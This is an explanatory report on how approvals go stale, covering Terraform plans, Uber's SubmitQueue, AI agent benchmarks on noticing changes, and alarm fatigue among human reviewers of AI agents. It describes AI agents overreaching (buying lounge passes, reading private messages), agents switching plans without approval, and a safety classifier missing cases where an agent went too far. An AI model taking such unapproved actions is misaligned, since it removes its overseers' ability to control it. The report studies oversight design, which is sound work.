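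This check is triggered by any change to Terraform's own record. When a team applies one plan, every other plan made from the same version of the record becomes stale, even if it concerns a different server. A plan with no changes may be an exception, since one user in the same thread applied one and found the serial number unchanged. When a plan goes stale, the error doesn't explain why. *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, another forum thread, recommends fetching both versions of the record and comparing them.

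| Change after someone saves the plan | Does the stale-plan check catch it? |
|---|---|
| A colleague applies another plan from the same record | Yes, even if it is unrelated |
| A colleague resizes a server with a different tool | No |
| A colleague installs software inside a server | No |
| The login used to apply the plan leads to a different account | No |
| The company no longer needs the server | No |

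*terraform apply when external change happens* (2021) is a hands-on test of the case in the second row. The tester saved a plan to change a server from size t2.micro to t2.medium, then used Amazon's command-line tool to change it to t2.small. Terraform's record still had the old serial number, so Terraform accepted the plan and made the server a t2.medium. The tester was relieved that the server ended up as planned, but if a colleague had chosen t2.small for a reason, that change would have been lost and the reviewer would never have heard of it.

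If the team applies its configuration without a saved file, Terraform inspects the real servers, writes a new plan and asks for approval again. This catches outside changes to anything Terraform manages, but not to the software inside a server, as HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* points out. Someone also has to be there to review the new plan. For one setup on its hosted service, HashiCorp warns that Terraform may apply changes that nobody had the chance to review. To run exactly what the reviewer approved, the team therefore has to skip the new inspection, because it produces a plan the reviewer hasn't seen.

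A team can partly work around this with a run that only updates the record to match the real servers, as described in HashiCorp's *New Terraform Planning Options*. It can schedule these runs as often as it likes. If a run finds and records an outside change, the serial number should go up and any saved plan should become stale. The stale-plan check would then cover outside changes too, but it would still stop plans that those changes don't affect.

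HashiCorp's hosted service also uses a time limit. According to *Run modes and options*, the service discards a saved plan when the record changes, and may also discard one that nobody confirms "within a few weeks". That limit applies to plans still waiting for a person's decision, so it mainly removes abandoned ones. HashiCorp also advises teams to have only one plan outstanding at a time, approve it promptly, and stop people from changing the servers by other routes.

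### Code changes that age while they wait

The best field data on how an approval's age affects its validity come from the transport company Uber, where thousands of programmers add to a few very large collections of code. A programmer copies the main version, edits the copy and gets a reviewer's approval. Meanwhile, other programmers change the main version. Ananthanarayanan, Ardekani and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Master Green at Scale*, studied how often an approved change then breaks the main version, meaning that the code fails its tests or no longer compiles.

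Over a year, changes based on a copy between one and ten hours old had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of breaking the main version, and the risk rose with age. Age may not account for all of this, because large changes probably take longer to finish and review and may contain more mistakes.

A second measurement comes closer to isolating stale approvals. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues counted a real conflict only if the newest change worked on its own, the earlier ones worked without it, and all of them together failed. The chance of a real conflict was 5 per cent with two pending changes to related parts of the code and 40 per cent with 16. If each of the 15 other changes had independently carried a 5 per cent risk, the chance of at least one conflict would have been 54 per cent, so the growth is roughly what one would expect from having more changes that could conflict.

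This suggests that a change's age matters at Uber largely because other people's changes accumulate while it waits. More changes may arrive in the ten minutes before a launch than in ten hours over a quiet weekend, when there may be none. Before Uber released a new version of its rider app, for example, programmers added hundreds of changes within minutes, too quickly for a one-hour expiry date to stop any of them. Each change had passed its tests, but together they made the app perform much worse, and engineers spent several hours finding out which ones were responsible.

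Uber's solution is a system called SubmitQueue. When a programmer submits a change that a reviewer has approved, SubmitQueue combines it with the latest main version, builds the result and runs the tests again. It adds the change if everything passes, and otherwise rejects it and gives a reason. The approval has no expiry date, and Ananthanarayanan and colleagues describe no second human review at this stage. In one week before SubmitQueue, the main version of Uber's iPhone code worked only 52 per cent of the time. They report that Uber's main versions have worked at all times since its introduction.

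The recheck takes far more work than checking a date. If each change took 30 minutes to test and 1,000 arrived in a day, a system that tested them one at a time would keep the last one waiting for over 20 days. SubmitQueue predicts which combinations of changes it will need to test and tests those in parallel. It also works out which changes affect separate parts of the code, so that these don't have to wait for each other. *CI at Scale* (2025) describes Uber's later improvements to the system, which handles tens of thousands of changes a month. The paper's conference abstract reports that these improvements cut the system's use of testing resources by about 53 per cent.

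Tests can replace a reviewer only on the questions they cover. As with the clinic's extended lease, the reason for a change can disappear while the code still passes every test. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues didn't measure how often a second reviewer would have rejected a change that SubmitQueue accepted, so the study supports using automatic rechecks to determine whether the code works, but not whether anyone still wants the change.

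### When a fixed expiry date is defensible

An organisation can calculate an expiry date if material changes arrive at a steady and roughly known rate. With an average of λ material changes a day, the chance that an approval has met none after t days is e^(−λt). To keep the chance of a stale approval at or below r, the approval should last no longer than

t = −ln(1 − r) / λ.

Suppose a material change affects the clinic's plans once every 50 days on average, and the clinic accepts a 5 per cent risk. The limit is 0.051 × 50, or about 2.6 days, just long enough for an approval given on Thursday morning to cover Saturday night.

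By the same calculation, if the clinic sends every approval that reaches the 2.6-day limit back to the reviewer, 95 per cent of those reviews are needless because the approval is still good. Where software can observe the relevant events, checking the conditions just before the action avoids nearly all of these reviews and also catches a change that comes an hour after the approval.

Software can't observe some changes, and nobody thinks to list others. An expiry date can't detect these changes either, but it limits how long they can build up before a person looks at the plan again. It is a reasonable backstop if renewal is quick and a delay does little harm. An expiry date wouldn't help in the device network, because approvals there were about as unreliable after one step as after eight.

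An expiry date is also justified when the approval itself depends on time. The reviewer agreed to a move on Saturday night, so the approval should lapse on Sunday morning if the move hasn't started. The same applies if the reviewer's authority ends on a known day or the law sets a time limit. In these cases the expiry date comes from a known condition, so nobody has to estimate how fast the world changes.

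Whatever the limit, the clock should start when someone collected the information, as it does in the measurements by Shraga and colleagues. If the reviewer approves the move on Thursday using disk figures from Monday, three days of the limit have already passed. Shraga and colleagues also recommend that each approval say what to do if it expires, and warn that doing nothing isn't always safe. If an approval expired after the clinic's database was copied but before the reception software was switched over, the new copy could be missing the latest bookings. The expiry date should therefore decide whether the move may start, and the plan should state separately what to do if the move runs late.

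## Tests of whether AI agents notice that the world has changed

A language model acting as the executor, unlike an automatic recheck or an expiry date, might connect a storm warning to the clinic's move. But to alert a reviewer, it has to check conditions again after the approval, recognize that what it finds matters to the plan, and then respond, and it can fail at any of these steps.

Several research groups have tested agents on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) in which the agent reads some facts early on and those facts then change. The researchers check whether the agent's final action fits the new situation. No human approves a plan in these tests.

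### Planning in cities that change

*LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,237 planning tasks in simulated versions of Shanghai, Tokyo, Singapore, London, New York and Cape Town. The agents find restaurants, plan routes and arrange group meetings, using simulated apps for maps, local services, news and messages. In 1,088 tasks the world stays fixed. Each of the other 149 starts with the same request and facts as one of the fixed tasks, but events during the task usually change the right answer.

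In a changing task, the agent submits a provisional plan and names a time for its next query. The simulated clock moves to that time, and any events scheduled before then take effect. The agent can query the apps again before it gives a final answer.

Zhou and colleagues ran these tasks in two settings. In Task-Only Dynamics, each task includes only the events written for it. Shared Dynamics adds unrelated events in the same city, such as a dental practice closing for the day. In both settings, the agent has to find the events by querying the apps.

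Average success on the 149 tasks was 19.1 per cent when the world stayed fixed. It fell to 5.7 per cent in the Task-Only setting and 4.0 per cent in the Shared setting, relative falls of 70.3 and 79.3 per cent.

Success in the fixed world was a poor predictor of success in the changing one. In the Task-Only setting, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell from 22.8 per cent in the fixed world to 2.7 per cent in the changing one, while Grok 4.5's fell only from 14.8 to 10.1 per cent. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best in the changing world in both settings, with 14.1 and 13.4 per cent. Differences among the weaker models mean little because they rest on so few successes. Claude Opus 5's scores of 4.7 and 1.3 per cent, for example, represent seven tasks and two tasks.

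The scoring rules account for part of the fall. In a changing task, the agent must make the right choice and also copy the full text of every relevant notice, so an agent that picks the right restaurant but paraphrases the closure notice fails. Gemini 3.7 Flash made the right final choice in 17.4 per cent of Task-Only tasks, but its official score was 14.1 per cent. Without the copying rule, its fall would be smaller but still large.

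The drops in performance show how agents perform when a material change has already occurred. They don't show how often plans go wrong in real cities, because the researchers chose a new right answer for most tasks and then wrote events to produce it.

### Failing to look

In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to arrange dinner in London for eight people on low budgets. One of them, Priya, needed vegetarian food. At 11:14 the agent looked up a restaurant called The Buttery, which was cheap enough, served vegetarian food and could seat eight. It submitted The Buttery as its provisional choice, and the clock moved to 12:30.

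At 11:22 The Buttery closed for a private function, and at 11:38 Priya said she no longer needed vegetarian food. The second change made another restaurant, Bill's, the right answer. At 12:30 the agent submitted The Buttery again without making any queries, saying Bill's was unsuitable because it had no vegetarian food. Checking only The Buttery would have caught the closure but not Priya's update, which made a rejected option acceptable.

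Zhou and colleagues classified the main cause of each failed run in the changing tasks. In 79.4 per cent of these runs, the agent missed an update it could have found and carried on with old information. This was the most common cause for every model. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the causes, Claude Opus 5 chose among them, and three people screened the results. Both models were also among the nine tested. Each run could have only one main cause, so the figure does not include mistakes the agent would have made later if it had checked for updates.

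The agents' query records, which don't depend on that classification, support the same conclusion. Agents made about 72 to 95 per cent of their queries in the first third of the simulated time, depending on the model and setting. Gemini 3.7 Flash made 25.9 queries per task and GPT-5.6 Sol made 8.6, but both made over 80 per cent of them early. Models that made more of their queries late tended to succeed more often, though with only nine models this is weak evidence that late queries were the reason.

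In the Task-Only setting, 20.6 per cent of runs that reached a relevant event then queried the place or requirement it affected. Among runs that had looked up the affected information before the event, about 69 per cent checked it again and 31.1 per cent did not. If the 20.6 per cent includes those rechecks, at most about 30 per cent of runs had looked up the information beforehand. Most agents had probably never looked it up, before or after the event.

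That is plausible because 188 of the 309 events in the test changed what a user or participant wanted, as when Priya dropped her dietary requirement. An agent cannot have read a message before it was sent, so software that only rechecks what the executor read before the approval would miss many of these changes.

*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, October 2026) tested what makes an agent recheck information it has already seen. In one task, the agent uses email, a calendar and an online portal to book a suitable clinic appointment. The portal shows a session's location, but when the agent moves on to the booking form, the software changes the location without announcing it. The original page stays available and shows the new location. In an insurance task, the policy's reimbursement limit changes in the same way. The agent has to approve the claim minus the deductible (the part the customer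 pays), up to the current limit. For an invented claim of $1,500 with a $200 deductible, a fall in the limit from $2,000 to $1,000 would cut the correct payment from $1,300 to $1,000.

The researchers varied what the agent saw just before it acted.

| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder to check, with a link | Current value on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
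| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

The reminder in the booking task named the session to verify and linked to it, but the agent followed the link in only one of 16 runs. Showing the current location on the confirmation screen worked far better. Of the 16 bookings, 13 succeeded only with the location on the screen, and none succeeded only with the reminder. The agent was limited to 48 actions, so the display may have helped partly by saving it the actions needed to return to the original page.

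Claude Opus 5 failed every booking without help but got every insurance claim right, because it reopened the policy in all ten runs. One likely reason for the difference is that the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at approval, while the booking instructions had no similar wording. An organisation could easily add such wording to an approved plan, for example "confirm that the clinic is closed when the move starts". Relying on wording alone would be unwise, because Claude Sonnet 5 had the same insurance instructions and reopened the policy in only one of ten runs.

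These samples are small, and the researchers ran each case only once, in a simulated workplace. The booking result remains statistically significant after they correct for the number of comparisons, but the improvement for Claude Sonnet 5 does not.

### Failing to see that a change matters

An agent may see a change and not connect it to its plan. In a LiveGeo task in the Shared setting, Gemini 3.7 Flash was choosing a restaurant and received a mixed list of notices. The two relevant notices were that one restaurant was closed for the morning and that another was opening early for breakfast. The agent chose a third restaurant, and the only notice in its final report was an expired one about security at a university. Zhou and colleagues point out that this shows an omission but doesn't prove that the other notices distracted the agent.

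Models sometimes failed tasks they had completed in the Task-Only setting when unrelated events were added. The failure rate on these tasks rose from 42.1 per cent with the fewest unrelated events to 75.0 per cent with the most. Some of these failures are probably due to chance, because a model that completes a hard task once will often fail it the next time under the same conditions. Chance doesn't obviously explain the rise, though tasks with more unrelated events may also have been harder in other ways.

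In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied agents that work through a computer's command line. They took runs in which an agent had succeeded, identified an assumption the run depended on, such as where a tool was located, and changed the environment to make that assumption false. The goal was unchanged and still achievable. The agents did much worse, and often came across evidence of the change without working out the cause or revising their approach. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), where agents must infer hidden rules that later change, current models also had trouble exploring and adapting.

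This kind of failure is the most worrying for a change like the storm, because a storm warning arrives as one notice among many and the executor has to work out for itself that the move depends on the power supply. A failed condition, by contrast, comes with a label, such as "clinic closed: false", and its relevance is already settled.

### Failing to act on a change

Zhou and colleagues gave three models every relevant notice as it appeared, in a setting called Explicit Update, to find out how much of the difficulty came from finding the changes. The figures for individual models in the second column below were calculated from the reported relative falls.

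| Model | World stays fixed | Agent receives the notices | Agent must find them | Agent must find them among unrelated events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.2% | about 23% | 14.1% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.5% | about 15% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.1% | about 11% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Average | 21.9% | 16.3% | 7.2% | 5.4% |

On average, success was 14.7 points lower in the Task-Only setting than in the fixed world. Giving agents the notices recovered 9.1 of those points, or about three fifths. Agents lost the other 5.6 points by failing to understand the notices or to change the plan correctly, and GPT-5.6 Sol lost the most at this stage. The notices therefore help a great deal but don't make the agent reliable.

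Records of individual runs show a similar pattern. In the Task-Only setting, agents observed every relevant event in 14.1 per cent of runs. Of those runs, they reported the events correctly in 76.7 per cent but made the right decision in only 43.1 per cent, so in more than a third they reported everything correctly and still chose wrongly.

The change did not cause all of those wrong choices. The same models solved only 19.1 per cent of the tasks when nothing changed, so many would have failed anyway. The 43.1 per cent is also hard to compare with other figures, because runs that observed every event may have involved easier tasks or better models.

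Calling a reviewer is easier than replanning. To succeed in LiveGeo, an agent that learns of The Buttery's closure must find another restaurant that suits eight people, but to prompt a re-review it would only have to stop and report the closure. The 76.7 per cent rate for reporting events correctly is therefore a better guide to this ability than the 43.1 per cent rate for choosing correctly. However, the instructions required a report, and an agent can list a notice without recognising that it undermines the plan.

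*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) also notifies the agent of changes. It has 1,120 tasks built around a simulated smartphone, and its software adds high-priority events to the agent's context as notifications. In one example, a user plans to view a property with a friend and asks the agent to update the calendar if the friend suggests another time. The agent knows beforehand what kind of change to expect and receives a notification when it comes. Even so, the best score on these tasks was only 42.1 per cent, by a version of Claude 4 Sonnet that reasons at length before acting. The models tested are from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

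An executor that thinks for longer may judge a change better but respond too late. In *Gaia2*, the simulated clock keeps running while the model works out its answer. GPT-5 in its most thorough setting completed none of the time-sensitive tasks, but it completed 34.4 per cent of them when the researchers removed the delay.

### What follows for calling a reviewer

An executor can't report a change it hasn't seen. In LiveGeo, agents saw on average fewer than 30 per cent of the relevant events, however many queries they made in total. At that rate, an executor in the invented organisation with ten material changes a week would see fewer than three, while even the strict trigger fires on seven. The comparison is rough because LiveGeo's agents had no list of approved conditions to check. However, they had to name a time for their next query, which is a stronger prompt to look again than many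 real executors get.

It would therefore be unsafe to rely on the executor to check for changes. Separate software should read the listed conditions just before the action and give the executor their current values, as in the successful version of the booking task. For changes outside the list, the organisation can send the executor notices from sources such as weather services and staff calendars. Someone then has to decide which notices are important enough to send, as with the notifications in *Gaia2*. If storm warnings are left out, the executor will be no more likely to know about a storm than before.

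The benchmarks say much less about whether an executor would call a reviewer at the right times, because they score completed tasks.

| Test | How the agent learns of a change | Harmless changes | Credit for asking a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveGeo | It must query the apps, except in Explicit Update | Unrelated events in the Shared setting | None |
| EnvOS | It must reopen the page, unless the screen shows the value | A few control runs | None |
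| Gaia2 | Important events arrive as notifications | Spam and similar events in some tasks | Only for unclear or impossible requests |

If Claude Opus 5 had checked again at 12:30 and switched to Bill's, it would have made the right choice. But if a human had approved the original plan, the same switch would have meant carrying out a plan nobody had approved. An agent that stopped to ask whether to change restaurants would have failed the task, even though the organisation may want it to ask. An agent that adapts skilfully but never consults anyone could therefore score highly.

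Two of the benchmarks come closer to testing whether an agent decides to call on a human. *STT-Arena*, released in May 2026, includes impossible tasks, which the agent should recognise and report as impossible. *Gaia2* includes tasks with ambiguous, contradictory or impossible requests, where the agent should ask the user for clarification. GPT-5 succeeded in 20.6 per cent of these with minimal reasoning and 51.9 per cent with the most. But a request that is unclear from the start is easier to question than an approval that was sound when it was given, and an approved plan can still be feasible after the reason for it has gone.

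None of these scores measures needless alarms. In the insurance task, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded in all three control runs in which an unrelated policy changed and the current policy was on the screen, but an agent that failed 63 per cent of the time would still succeed in all three runs one time in twenty. *Gaia2* tests more harmless events but mixes them with random tool failures, so a lower score could come from either. In LiveGeo, an agent that stopped to reconsider its plan after every unrelated notice would lose no points if its final answer was right, but if it called a reviewer each time, the reviewer would have to deal with every interruption. Developers who train an executor to score well on such tests could end up with one that calls a reviewer far too often.

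To measure both kinds of error, researchers could give the agent an approved plan and a way to call the reviewer, then test it with matched harmful and harmless changes like those of Zheng and colleagues. In the meantime, an organisation can record what its executor looks up after each approval. For example, the absence of an alarm is some evidence that the clinic is closed if the executor checked the clinic's calendar at nine on Saturday night, but not if it checked nothing. Asking the executor how confident it is would hardly help in that case, because Zheng and colleagues found that models' stated confidence was close to chance at predicting whether an action was safe.

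## Experiments and records on reviewers who are asked too often

The best trigger for an organisation depends on how well its reviewers judge a case after they have already judged many others. The simulations had to assume how well they do, but psychologists have tested this in laboratories with alarms, and hospitals and software companies keep records of how staff respond to warnings. People who receive many alarms, most of them false or useless, respond to fewer of them and look less closely at each one. This decline is usually called alarm fatigue.

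### What false alarms do to people

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the cry-wolf effect in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers that they were about to receive an electric shock, cancelled the shock, and later threatened them again. Signs of fear, such as a faster heartbeat, were weaker the second time. Similarly, two midnight calls about harmless dips in disk space would make the clinic's reviewer more likely to dismiss a third call about patients in the building.

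Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, measured how people's responses to alarms change with the share that are genuine. Students worked on a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were genuine. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were genuine, which psychologists call probability matching. Most of the others responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

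Matching wastes most of an alarm's value, though it seems reasonable. Someone who can't tell genuine alarms from false ones and ignores three quarters of them will ignore about three quarters of the genuine ones. In the invented organisation with 1,000 changes a week, 9 per cent of the sensitive trigger's cases were material. A reviewer who opened 9 per cent of them at random would see, on average, fewer than one of the 9.5 material changes it flagged. With the strict trigger, a reviewer who matched would open 41 per cent of the cases and see about three of the seven material changes. At the clinic's costs, even a 9 per cent chance of a material change is worth a call, so a rested reviewer should open every case.

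Real reviewers probably do better than this, because an alarm usually includes some information about its cause. For example, "Clinic closed: false" gives a reviewer more information than a red light does.

In *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley had participants track a moving target while an automatic aid monitored gauges for faults. They distinguished compliance (acting when the aid raises an alarm) from reliance (leaving the gauges alone while the aid is silent). When the aid often missed faults, participants relied on it less and checked the gauges more often themselves. When it often gave false alarms, they complied with it and relied on it less, and their overall performance suffered more than it did with missed faults.

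This is a reason to take needless alarms seriously, but it doesn't show that, for approvals, they are worse than missed changes. The participants had gauges to look at, so they could catch faults the aid missed. The clinic's reviewer, asleep on Saturday night, has nothing to check and may never learn that the software missed a change.

### Rules written in advance

One remedy for too many questions is to have users answer them in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, which included sorting an inbox and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were part of the assigned tasks. The other seven were overreach, actions beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge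 pass and reading private messages.

The experiment had three conditions:

- **Case by case.** The participant approved or denied every action.
- **Model first.** A language model let eight actions through and sent ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Own rules.** Before the day began, the participant set one rule each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule was "allow", "ask" or "never". Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

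| | Case by case | Model first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who judged case by case (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan initially assigned participants at random, but later recruited more people for the rules condition alone. These later recruits didn't create the result, because the gap was 25.0 points (interval 9.8 to 40.2) in the initial randomised sample of 94, though only 16 of those people had rules. The gap between the own-rules and model-first conditions was smaller and was not statistically significant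 after correction for multiple comparisons.

The main reason is that participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent the decision back to them during the day, and then they usually said yes. Participants approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this condition. The 26 firm rules blocked 31 of the 46 overreach actions they covered, but the "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the day's tasks required.

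The assumption that rules set in advance beat live review depends on people being willing to commit to such rules, and most of these participants weren't. Both of the actions that touched private information were overreach, so "never" would have stopped them without blocking anything acceptable, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask". They couldn't know which actions would come up, and keeping the choice open must have seemed prudent. The experiment is much weaker evidence against firm rules themselves, since so few people wrote any.

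Yan can't tell from the data why people with rules approved more when a prompt appeared. Those who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts for it, so the people who did see them were a more permissive group. But that can't explain the gap in overreach blocked, because that figure counts all seven actions for every participant. Perhaps setting rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

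Fatigue is not a good explanation either, because the group with the most prompts blocked the most overreach. Eighteen decisions at about eight seconds each are probably too few to tire anyone. But the result shows that asking people fewer questions doesn't by itself make them answer the remaining ones better.

No real money or data was at stake, and "overreach" is defined by the assigned task, not by what the participant wanted. Someone who approved $12 of travel insurance may have wanted it. The rules also concerned kinds of action, whereas the clinic's conditions are facts that must hold. The difference between stopping and asking still applies to the clinic. If the clinic opens on Saturday night, software that cancels the move protects the appointments without anyone's help. Software that only calls the reviewer is applying an "ask" rule, so the protection depends on how well the reviewer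 answers at midnight.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger experiment on how closely people read such questions. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

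Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Some of this decline may be a selection effect, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

The testers' low starting point matters more than their decline. Turan's simulated reviewer catches everything at first and never falls below 20 per cent, so even when exhausted it does better than these testers did when fresh. When a reviewer catches fewer changes, a call is worthwhile only if a material change is much more likely. The threshold was a 1.5 per cent chance for the clinic's rested reviewer, but it is about 10 per cent for one who catches only 13.6 per cent of material changes and about 27 per cent for one who catches 5 per cent.

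Having a person review the commands that the classifier allowed would have helped very little. The testers refused only six of them, which would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

There are good reasons to think careful professionals would do better. The testers weren't working on their own projects, had nothing to lose, and may have assumed that a test environment was safe. Anthropic also published the result while making its classifier the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's article on the same feature, reports that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic acknowledges there that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully.

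In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as covered by something the user had said or approved earlier. Software that checks for stale approvals could easily make the same mistake.

### Seven months of code review

A reviewer's habits may take months to form, but laboratory sessions last only minutes. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. An agent submits a pull request, a proposed change to a project, and a reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or just comment. The data cover 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people who each reviewed at least ten of these requests.

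Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in order and divided them into ten equal groups.

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on particular lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approvals rose by about half and comments fell by 22 per cent. The median time from a request's submission to its review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. Between those halves, 52 per cent of reviewers became more approving, but 28 per cent became less so, and the rest didn't change.

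Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers had seen enough acceptable code that they stopped looking hard. Another possible explanation is that the code got better, since the main agents all received updates during 2025. If it did, approving more of it with fewer comments would be sensible. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality.

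They offer several checks, but none is conclusive. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, so the work probably didn't get easier in that respect. In the same projects, approvals of code written by people fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, while approvals of AI-written code rose from 30.7 per cent in January to 41.7 per cent in July. This suggests that reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything, although better AI code would produce the same split.

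A statistical model linked the rise in approvals to each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar date, though the two are hard to separate because experience grows with time. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign of less effort. Some link would appear even if effort stayed the same, because reviewers usually have less to say when they approve a change than when they ask for corrections. Counting how often the approved code later failed would be more informative than any of these checks.

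The longer delay includes the time a request spent waiting, so it doesn't show that people spent longer on each review. Whatever caused it, the delay matters for stale approvals, because if reviewers take ten hours longer to answer, the facts they are judging are ten hours older by then. At Uber, a few hours were enough to make a difference.

### Drug alerts in hospitals

Doctors have been getting automatic warnings for much longer than programmers have been using AI agents. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the hospital's software may warn that it interacts with another drug or that the dose is too high, and the doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of alerts.

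Overriding an alert can be the right decision. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug-interaction alerts over three years in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. Prescribers accepted 40 per cent of them. The researchers then took the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often and examined eight randomly chosen overrides by each. They judged 338 of these 496 overrides, or 68.2 per cent, to be appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as damage to the heart or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

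Even after the practices had screened out many unimportant alerts, doctors had good reason to override most of the sampled ones. The share of questions that people wave through is therefore a poor measure of how carefully they read them. To find that out, an organisation has to have somebody judge a sample of the decisions, as these researchers did.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations of why people stop responding to alerts. One is overload, from having too much work and too many useless alerts to sort through. The other is desensitisation, in which people gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. In the records of 112 primary care clinicians, the likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30 per cent for each extra reminder in a patient's visit, and by 10 per cent for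 every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones about the same patient.

Workload alone had no clear effect, and clinicians didn't gradually stop responding to a newly introduced alert. This favours the overload explanation, especially its claim about useless alerts, since a repeated reminder usually contains nothing new. The study only observed clinicians, so the patients who set off the most reminders may also have been the ones for whom the advice was hardest to follow. Still, the finding is a second reason, besides the shorter queue, to combine all alarms about one plan into a single case.

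Timing also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. A reviewer who opens the clinic's ticket to add a note may dismiss a question about Saturday's move for the same reason.

Among nurses too, more alerts seem to go with less attention. According to the research review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses in British hospitals who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses reported their own vigilance at a single point, so it is hard to say whether the alerts or the lower vigilance came first.

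### Cutting the alarms and counting the harm

*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen, Covelle and colleagues, 2014) describes a programme on one ward at Boston Medical Center. Many of the ward's heart monitors gave warnings that stopped when the reading returned to normal, so nurses could safely ignore most of them. The hospital removed these warnings, widened some alarm limits, and kept alarms that a nurse had to deal with in person. Audible alarms fell by 89 per cent. The staff found no case of harm from a missed heart problem, and emergency calls for resuscitation fell by half.

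The study compared one ward before and after the change. Such emergencies are rare, so the fall by half could easily be chance, and a small increase in harm could have gone unnoticed. But the method of cutting alarms is directly useful. The hospital removed the warnings that tended to resolve themselves. A clinic calendar that wrongly shows "open" for a few minutes would cause a similar false alarm, and rereading the calendar after a short wait would remove most of these without hiding a real decision to open.

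The opposite approach is to make an alarm harder to dismiss. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tried this in a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians, reported in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The alert warned about combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can make its effect dangerously strong. In one group, the software nearly always prevented clinicians from ordering the two together. Clinicians in that group dropped the order after 57 per cent of alerts, compared with 13.5 per cent in the control group.

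The researchers ended the trial early because four patients in the first group had waited too long for a drug they needed. An executor that holds a plan until a reviewer answers also risks a harmful delay in exchange for a human check. The clinic's move can wait, but for a plan to restore a failed server, the delay could do more harm than the change that prompted the review.

*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, counted 48 studies that examined alerts. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive ones and four a mixture. These counts don't measure how large the effects were. In some of the studies, staff who had previously dealt with too many alarms deliberately turned them off or avoided using them.

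### Coding agents in daily use

Programmers do the same with coding agents. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without their approval, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

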